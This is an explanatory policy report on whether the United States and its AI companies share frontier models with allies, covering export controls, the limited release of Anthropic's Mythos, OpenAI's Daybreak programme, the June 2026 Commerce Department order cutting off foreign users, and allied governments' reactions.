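# Will the United States and its companies share frontier AI with allies, and how can allies earn a part in building it?

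## What sharing frontier AI means and who decides

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, analyse documents and look for security flaws, among other tasks. Three American-owned companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lead the field. Almost every ally of the United States (a state with a defence treaty or close security partnership with it) therefore depends on models that foreign companies build and run under American law. A finance ministry in Tokyo or Warsaw can buy the same subscription as a bank in New York, but it cannot ensure that the subscription will still work next year, or that the model behind it will be as good as the one American agencies use.

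In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied twenty jurisdictions, each of which has to govern models made abroad by companies "it cannot license or tax". France and Canada are the closest to exceptions because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies fall short of the frontier in estimated computing power. Domestic regulation gives these governments little influence over the developers. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

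The dependence became urgent in 2026, when Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, and the US government in June ordered the company to cut off foreign users. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief published shortly before that order, described a fear among allies that Washington could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. Arrangements between the United States and its allies vary considerably, but they can be compared by what the United States or one of its companies shared, who made that decision, and what the ally gave in return.

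### How companies make, run and protect a model

A company trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, code and other data on specialised chips in large data centres. People in the industry call the chips and data centre capacity "compute". Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, which together with the model's design make up the whole working system. The weights are easy to copy, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model without the company's help.

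Most users never have access to a model's weights. They send questions over the internet to a data centre and receive answers. The company can record and filter these exchanges, slow them down or close the account. It has less control over what customers do with the answers. An outsider can ask a strong model a massive number of questions and train a cheaper one on the replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

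Export controls are legal limits on sending technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers the main controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Two of its tools matter especially for AI. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for exports that previously didn't need one.

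Lawyers disagree about how far these controls reach. Handing over weights is probably a release of technology. Answering a customer's question is a much harder case, because the customer sees no weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access alone does not reveal a technology. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it "a considerable stretch" to call ordinary use of a model a release, but expects the government to reply that distillation makes use equivalent to transfer. Anthropic still complied with the June order, so a cautious ally has to plan as though Washington can stop the use of a model as well as its transfer.

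### Forms of sharing, from a subscription to a vote

Ordinary commercial use is the lowest form of sharing. The ally's firms and ministries pay for the same tool as American customers and get whatever productivity gains it brings. This form is also the easiest to withdraw, because the company can close accounts under its terms of service and the US government can require a licence overnight.

Early or privileged use also gives users a head start. In cybersecurity, the head start can be worth more than the use itself, because a model that finds software flaws lets a bank or a power company repair its systems before attackers get a comparable tool. The advantage ends once the model goes on general sale. Until then, it depends on being on a short list of users, and whoever keeps the list can remove them.

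A provider can also adjust how much it gives within either of these forms, so two allies that both have "access" may get very different things. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might trade AI benefits for international cooperation, describes how an ally might get a model one to three generations old, a narrow model for medicine or logistics instead of a general one, or the best model at restricted speed.

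Evaluation access lets an ally's government body test a model, often before release. The ally learns what models are coming and how dangerous they may be, and its specialists gain experience they could not get otherwise, but it cannot put the model to productive use. This form, too, depends on continuing goodwill. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. By October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

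Hosting a model's weights locally is a real step up for an ally if the ally controls them. If an American company puts servers in an allied country but keeps control of the weights, the ally gets faster service and some legal protection for its data, but little independence. If the ally's own staff control the machines and the weights, nobody can recall the model, and it will keep working during a dispute. But it will become outdated unless the developer supplies a new version, and in most cases the ally still needs American export licences for the chips.

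Sharing training know-how goes further still, as it includes the data, the algorithms and above all the experienced people a country needs to build its own model. A government can stop teaching another country's engineers, but it cannot take back what they have learned. Without enough compute, however, a country with this know-how can build only small models.

The highest form of sharing is a vote over development and use, meaning a recognised right to help decide what the next model should be able to do, when it is safe to release, and who may use it for what. Weaker versions include regular briefings or an invitation to add tests to the set that developers run. A vote gives the ally more influence than any copy of a finished model, but it is also more fragile, because it lasts only as long as the other side honours the agreement behind it.

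### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which strengthens the receiver enough to shift that balance. Giving the receiver control rights over the most advanced models, or unmonitored use of them, would be power sharing. The essay acknowledges that the distinction is blurry, because even money starts to look like power if the sum is very large and the giver cannot take it back.

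A ten-year agreement that entitled an ally to every American frontier model on the day American firms got it would be a generous form of benefit sharing. The ally's hospitals and software companies would do as well as their American counterparts, and its armed forces might gain on a hostile neighbour. But the ally would gain no power relative to the United States and might lose some, because the more thoroughly its offices reorganised their work around the models, the more a cut-off would hurt. People in California and Washington would still decide what the next model can do and which requests it will refuse.

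The verdict depends on how the guarantee works in practice. An ally with unlimited, unmonitored access to the model could distil it or use it to build a competitor, which would change the ally's position. Holding the weights would also change its position, because the ally could then enforce the guarantee itself. As long as the provider monitors use and can end it, the guarantee remains a benefit, however much the ally uses the model. A say over the next model is different because it lets the ally object before a decision takes effect.

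### Who decides

The companies hold the model weights, so they decide first. They choose when to release a model, on what terms and with which safeguards, and they may refuse a customer. During 2026 they lost much of this freedom to the White House.

In the 2 June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to select those partners. The order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Practice soon diverged from the order. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.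 That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the White House now decides who gets early access and when the public gets access, without explicit authority from Congress. Conner is a critic of the administration, but the GPT-5.6 episode supports his description, because OpenAI had planned an open launch and gave it up on request.

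The June order does not mention allied governments. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, decides which models count as covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Three days after the order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the director of national intelligence to analyse foreign AI and the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. This is the memorandum's only provision for allies, and it covers intelligence about threats rather than access to models.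 The administration also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American personnel depend. An ally that relies on a commercial subscription accepts the risk that a company will do so.

The Commerce Department decides what may leave the country. Its June order to Anthropic applied export controls to models and to the provision of access to them, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Earlier letters of this type had usually concerned chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department's controls on compute are older and firmer. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need licences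 to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many buyers that have American headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The department cited the risk that chips would be diverted. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States and Singapore is a close security partner, but the rule exempts neither country.

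Congress has the widest powers but has used them least. It controls federal spending, and it passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department its authority over exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing funds, and suggests that lawmakers might consider binding federal testing requirements. Conner would go further and have Congress give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such legislation would at least give allies published rules.

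### Why a company's promise is not enough

Suppose a developer signs a five-year contract to supply an allied government. The contract does not bind the US government. If the Commerce Department then requires a licence and refuses to grant one, the developer has to stop the service or break American law. The ally may be left with a claim for damages, but many commercial contracts excuse a supplier whose performance has become illegal.

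A president's promise also has limits. The June executive order and memorandum both end with a standard clause saying that they give nobody a right to enforce them against the United States. Policy also changes quickly between administrations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on the spread of AI technology, including its country-by-country caps on chips, which governments and companies had only just begun to plan around. The White House cannot simply make promises on a company's behalf either. Nothing in the June order obliges a developer to serve an ally, so a lasting arrangement needs the consent of both the government and the company.

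*Sharing the AI Windfall* treats credibility as a key challenge for any such bargain, because a state will give up something valuable only if it believes the return will last. Its suggested remedies include a record of kept promises, small reversible steps by each side, penalties agreed in advance (perhaps with assets in escrow) and ratified treaties. According to the essay, these might all fail if one country got so far ahead in AI that it could break its word with almost no consequences. Short of that point, much depends on when the ally contributes. A country that supplies electricity, fresh data or testing skill month by month can stop if a licence changes, which it could not do if it had contributed everything at the start.

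## Who was given Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. According to the company, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that defend widely used software, in a limited release called Project Glasswing. Over the next two months, allied governments and banks tried to get access too.

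News reports mostly used only the name "Mythos", which covers several models. In April and May it meant Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, "no longer in preview" according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, and has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2. The version matters because the European Union's agency eventually received an older one than other users had.

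### The first list

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners. They include the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies bill.

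Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. The model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Some of this work helped allies that had no access to the model, because a fix to OpenBSD or Linux protects servers in Japan as well as in the United States. It didn't help protect software that foreign banks or ministries had commissioned for themselves, which nobody given access had any reason to examine.

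Anton Leicht's *Cut Off*, an essay on the future of access to frontier AI, describes people in allied capitals reading the announcement and finding only US-based corporations. It is hard to confirm that the whole list was American because 40 of the organisations are unnamed. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* mentions "a handful of European partners" among the early users without naming any, while CPO Magazine reported that nobody in Europe outside the United Kingdom had early access before June. The best-documented exception is Britain's AI Security Institute, which was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

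### Washington's objection and the June expansion

By mid-April, officials and bankers outside the United States feared that they would be told less about Mythos than their American counterparts, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access, for a total of roughly 120. At the end of April, the White House told the company that it opposed the plan. The reasons were security and compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement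 reported in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

These reasons would call for different remedies. Anthropic could address a security objection by vetting new users more carefully. Vetting would not solve a shortage of compute, because even a trustworthy new user could slow the service for existing users, including the National Security Agency.

The White House's objection held for about a month. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had opposed in April. It said it had first worked closely with its partners, the security industry and the US government for several weeks. No law had given the White House a veto over the list, but Anthropic appears to have waited for its agreement.

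Anthropic said it admitted organisations based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Newcomers also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic refused to identify the countries, IDM reported, but the Financial Times obtained a list, which Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeated. The countries listed were Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand. NATO and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly among the organisations. A defence treaty with the United States was not required, since India and Switzerland have none. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that a treaty did not guarantee access either, since Poland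 and the Baltic states, which are NATO members and face constant Russian cyberattacks, are not on it.

### What Japan, Canada and the European Union obtained

Japan got access to Mythos through the US Treasury. On 12 May its three largest banks met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on giving them the model, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Finance minister Satsuki Katayama met Bessent the same day and heard that access would take about two weeks. Three weeks later, on 2 June, she announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions could now use Mythos Preview, as the two finance ministries had agreed, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

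Katayama told reporters that the government had paid nothing and that the banks' contracts were a private matter between them and Anthropic, "at least in principle, even if the government is taking a leading role". Katayama argued for putting banks first because finance cannot function without cross-border dealings, and an especially large volume of instantaneous transactions runs between Japan and the United States. A breach in Tokyo could therefore quickly become an American problem. Katayama also said that Japanese institutions rely relatively heavily on systems they run on their own premises, the kind of software that American companies' repairs would miss.

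Canada gained access in the same expansion, through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, as BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported. The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the model would help defenders understand vulnerabilities and test systems responsibly. The article also notes that Canada still depends on the will of an American company, even as its government planned to publish a strategy that week for its own AI capacity.

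The European Union had the hardest time getting access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that a European Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers over AI developers began in August. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing.

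The agreement in principle left the terms open, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The June order then cut off foreign users, and even after Washington lifted it, Mythos 5 at first went only to approved American organisations. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine reported that ENISA is allowed to use it only for defence and does not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

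The EU's new legal powers may have helped it get the model, but the dates fit more than one explanation. Anthropic agreed in principle two months before the powers took effect and handed over the model about six weeks after. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference. Japan's quicker success was partly luck, since its access began before the June order, but it also had a minister dealing directly with a US cabinet member who was willing to help.

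### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI also restricted its cyber tools in the same months, but it set three levels of access. Anyone could use its general model, GPT-5.5, with the standard safeguards. Defenders who passed an identity check could join Trusted Access for Cyber, under which the same model refused fewer of their requests. From 7 May, OpenAI offered the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a small group responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It differed mainly in carrying out riskier work, such as trying to break into a system whose owner had authorised the test.

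Daybreak is OpenAI's name for the wider programme around these tools. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* judged it more open than Anthropic's release but still carefully gated. The difference was considerable for allies, because Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview, including its ability to write ordinary software, whereas a foreign company that OpenAI had not selected lost only the riskiest functions. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced on 22 June that the company was releasing a stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber, again to selected defenders, and reported that within the past month it had set up access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU bodies including ENISA.

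Rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI helped allies. Katayama said that Japan had obtained GPT-5.5 before Mythos. OpenAI offered its model to the European Commission while Anthropic was still under pressure to share its own. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, within about a week of its release in September. A second supplier protects an ally against one company's refusal, but much less against the US government, which restricted models from both companies in June.

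### Leicht's argument that access will become scarce

Leicht regards the spring of 2026 as an early sign of a lasting change, and expects the best models to be scarce for reasons that reinforce one another. Many governments outside the United States are instead planning for abundant AI, and assume that whoever uses it best will succeed.

A developer that fears misuse will give a dangerous model first to defenders, then to customers it trusts, and to everyone else only when the model is no longer the best. Distillation adds a commercial motive to restrict access. If a competitor can distil a new model within six months, the developer has only six months to recover its research costs. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and more conditions tied to a customer's country, even for models that pose little danger.

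The next constraint is compute. Serving one more customer can cost a frontier AI developer far more than it costs an office software company. European officials sometimes take comfort from the history of office software, which American suppliers were happy to sell in every market because each extra customer cost them so little. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a software company sells a ministry 1,000 licences at $200 each. The program already exists and copying it is nearly free, so the company keeps almost all of the $200,000. An AI developer owns 1,000 servers, each of which can run ten copies of a model at once, and its present customers keep 9,500 of the 10,000 copies busy. The ministry wants 1,000 copies to search its code for flaws, but the developer has only 500 to spare. To supply the other 500, it must take copies from other customers or install 50 more servers,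 which would cost $15 million at $300,000 each, excluding electricity.

Leicht calls providing access a zero-sum game, and in the example it is one until the new servers arrive. After that the argument weakens, because $15 million spread over four years is about $312,500 a month, which a large bank or ministry could pay. Compute is therefore a serious obstacle in a model's first months, when defenders most want the model, and more a question of price later.

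Government involvement could also limit allies' access. An intelligence agency that knows of undisclosed flaws in foreign systems would want to learn which of them a new model is about to expose, and it would have little reason to speed the model's release to everyone else. Leicht also expects an administration that bargains over trade and security together to use AI access as leverage. An ally could then meet every security condition, pay the full price and still lose access over a tariff dispute.

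One good reply to this is that developers want foreign revenue, and a company that turns away customers leaves them to its rivals. Leicht accepts that new markets and goodwill have value but thinks that costs and American politics will often outweigh them. Another is that capabilities become cheap as they age. Leicht answers that attackers and competitors will have the newest model, so getting last year's at a low price is little help. A third is that a limited release meant to give defenders time has no obvious purpose once they have made their repairs. Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted people to use models of this class at scale, and in June it said it expected many other companies to have them within six to twelve months. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also argues that restrictions will not fully stop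 such technology from spreading.

### What anyone could buy by December

Events soon tested these predictions. On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 is built on the same base model as Mythos 5 but has strict safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company considered its new guardrails good enough for a general release. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards. The defenders had not finished their repairs. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described checking and patching them as the new bottleneck. So the limited release ended, for most purposes, because the company had found a way to block dangerous requests.

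OpenAI moved even faster with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Daybreak organisations got it first, on 3 September, that paying customers were due to follow within days, and that OpenAI was reserving the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers.

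Prices fell too. By December Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model for technical work, to individual subscribers as well as companies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of Mythos Preview's spring price. Leicht had expected each new frontier model to cost more than the last. The saving on a whole task may be smaller, because Anthropic promotes the model for jobs in which it runs for days and coordinates hundreds of subordinate copies, all of which use tokens.

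The optimists were closer to the truth about general work, at least in 2026, but not about cybersecurity. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about hacking, most of Anthropic's applications pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which was already on public sale at the start of June. A hospital's security team in Lisbon with an ordinary subscription may therefore get a six-month-old model's answer on the one subject for which allied governments had wanted Mythos. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which some ministries will find hard to accept.

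Access to the restricted tier has become more regular. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels, and Glasswing's members are moving into the highest. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* says that every level includes Mythos 5.2 and that even independent researchers may apply for the lowest. An ally's defenders no longer need a finance minister to request access for them. Anthropic still decides each application, though, and Leicht's point about government has held up best, because the June order showed that Washington could remove foreign users whom the company had already approved.

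### The role Anthropic sees for allies

Anthropic set out its own view of allies during the dispute over Mythos, in a policy paper published on 14 May, *2028* (2026). The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, Chinese laboratories have nearly caught up by using smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, and the Chinese government has gained a matching advantage in surveillance and cyberattack.

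To reach the first outcome, Anthropic asks American policymakers to close the gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to punish and deter distillation, and to promote exports of American AI. The company would profit from all three measures, since the first two hold back competitors and the third finds customers. The measures may also conflict with each other. Distillers hide behind fraudulent accounts, so the checks needed to catch them also apply to honest foreign customers, which is part of what Leicht predicted.

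In the paper, Anthropic treats allies mainly as suppliers and customers. It credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States with creating the technology inside the most advanced chips, and it wants democracies to adopt AI faster. It also expects a strong lead to attract partners into a coalition that sets international norms for AI. None of its three requests would guarantee those partners access to a model or give them a part in developing one. In the future Anthropic prefers, the few laboratories leading the field in 2028 are all in the United States.

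## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, within a month of Anthropic's policy paper, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was a serious obstacle to Anthropic's hopes of selling American AI throughout the democratic world. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

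### The executive order and the letter

President Trump's executive order, signed ten days before the letter, was much gentler towards the companies. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government testing, so Anthropic had no framework to follow when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The order also directed officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, all of them American, get tools of this kind for their own defence.

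Anthropic had already done much of what the framework would call for. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours probing Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Still, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Officials feared that users could get past the models' safeguards and that hostile governments might use the models for cyberattacks.

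The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It disabled both models that night and left its older ones running. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

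The executive order's disclaimer of any mandatory licensing did not protect Anthropic, because it covers only the order's own section on frontier models. A later clause preserves the authority each department already has by law, and Lutnick used that authority.

### How export law reached Anthropic's own staff

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the department's "is informed" letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter covered direct exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A licence for a bank in Tokyo would not by itself have covered the bank's subsidiary in London.

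The letter also covered "deemed exports", so it applied to people inside the United States. Suppose a German engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office asks Mythos 5 to check some code. If the model is controlled technology, and if using it amounts to receiving that technology, the law treats the exchange as an export to Germany, although nothing has left California. Normally an employer would seldom need a licence for a German engineer, because it needs one only if sending the same technology to Germany would require one. The June letter required a licence for every destination, so it applied to every foreign nationality. An allied government's engineers would be in the same position if they joined an American laboratory to help build a model.

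Customers were harder to sort than employees. An internet address gives a rough idea of where someone is, and a payment card may reveal the country of the bank, but neither shows citizenship. To Anthropic, a Canadian nurse in Ohio looks the same as her American colleagues. Many people also use the models through other companies' software and never deal with Anthropic. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and every answer to a foreigner might have broken the law.

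If the letter had applied only to users abroad, Anthropic could have tried to block foreign connections and keep serving Americans. Because it also applied to foreigners in the United States, American businesses lost the models too, and some influential people joined allies in complaining. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. A developer that checked every customer's nationality could obey the next such order without inconveniencing Americans, and allies would then have fewer people in the United States supporting them.

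The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the department's website, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department a power that, judging by the letter, it seems to think it already has. The firm accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using that rule to restrict every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

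### Americans first, then the public

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the permission covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

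The exemption depended on a person's employer. A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, while the French government's cybersecurity staff could not. This is a little odd for a control that was first based on users' nationality, and it suggests that by late June the department was more worried about which institutions would supervise the model. That reasoning could have favoured a well-run agency in an allied country, but the institutions the department approved, after two weeks of choosing which ones it trusted, were American.

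On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. According to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to new models for testing, staff to work alongside them, and significant compute for their research. In effect, the US government gained better evaluation access during a dispute about foreigners' access. None of Anthropic's specific promises gave allied governments anything similar.

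Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other domestic and international partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence, but it appears to have been waiting for an approval that the law did not require, much as it had in the spring. The end of the formal controls therefore changed little at first for foreign ministries hoping to use Mythos 5.

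### How Washington treated its allies

The 12 June letter exempted no ally. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reports that it applied even to the other members of the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), with which the United States shares some of its most sensitive intelligence. The department might have granted a licence to Australia more readily than to Russia, but the letter required one for both.

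The European Commission accepted that a government may need emergency measures against serious risks but objected that these "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier challenged journalists to find "a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The timing made matters worse, because the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The order highlighted Europe's dependence on American AI just as Europeans were helping the United States reduce its own dependence in those supplies.

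Other politicians took up the idea of a kill switch. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had turned off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were trying out. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the episode a further step towards normalising such cut-offs. The Commission and the council concluded that Europe needed more technology of its own.

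Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to take part in the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Regnier had mainly asked for equal treatment under American decisions, while Sharaf was asking for a role in making them. Washington had offered neither. A role in the decisions would give a partner some protection even if one went against it.

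Allied leaders had an early chance to raise the order with Trump when the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France the following week. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to join the leaders for a working lunch on AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence institute RUSI, says the participants did not discuss the order and reached no conclusion. Hurel describes the meeting as an attempt by European leaders to join a conversation between the White House and one company.

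### The Ankara summit

The dispute was unresolved as NATO prepared to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Fable 5 was back on sale, but European governments and EU institutions still wanted Mythos. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico, wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because the United States decided which allies could use the most advanced models. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, were testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence, so an ally could reasonably wonder how many weaknesses in its own networks the Americans would find before it did.

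Before the summit, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt to the changing threat and that its members could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first. Estonia, which borders Russia, was among the allies missing from the reported Glasswing list.

Stanciuc expected the official proceedings to barely mention the subject and governments to argue about it on the sidelines. NATO is a poor place to settle it. The alliance can agree on common defences and buy some systems jointly, but Anthropic holds the model and the Commerce Department issues the licences. An ally that wanted Mythos had to persuade both of them and the president, whatever the other members thought.

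### Selective access at the top

Several observers conclude from these events that Washington wants allies to use American AI widely but intends to choose who gets the best of it. Axios predicted in July that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases" when it came to the most advanced AI. On this view, shared values and old security ties are no longer enough, and the administration asks what each partner can do to help the United States win.

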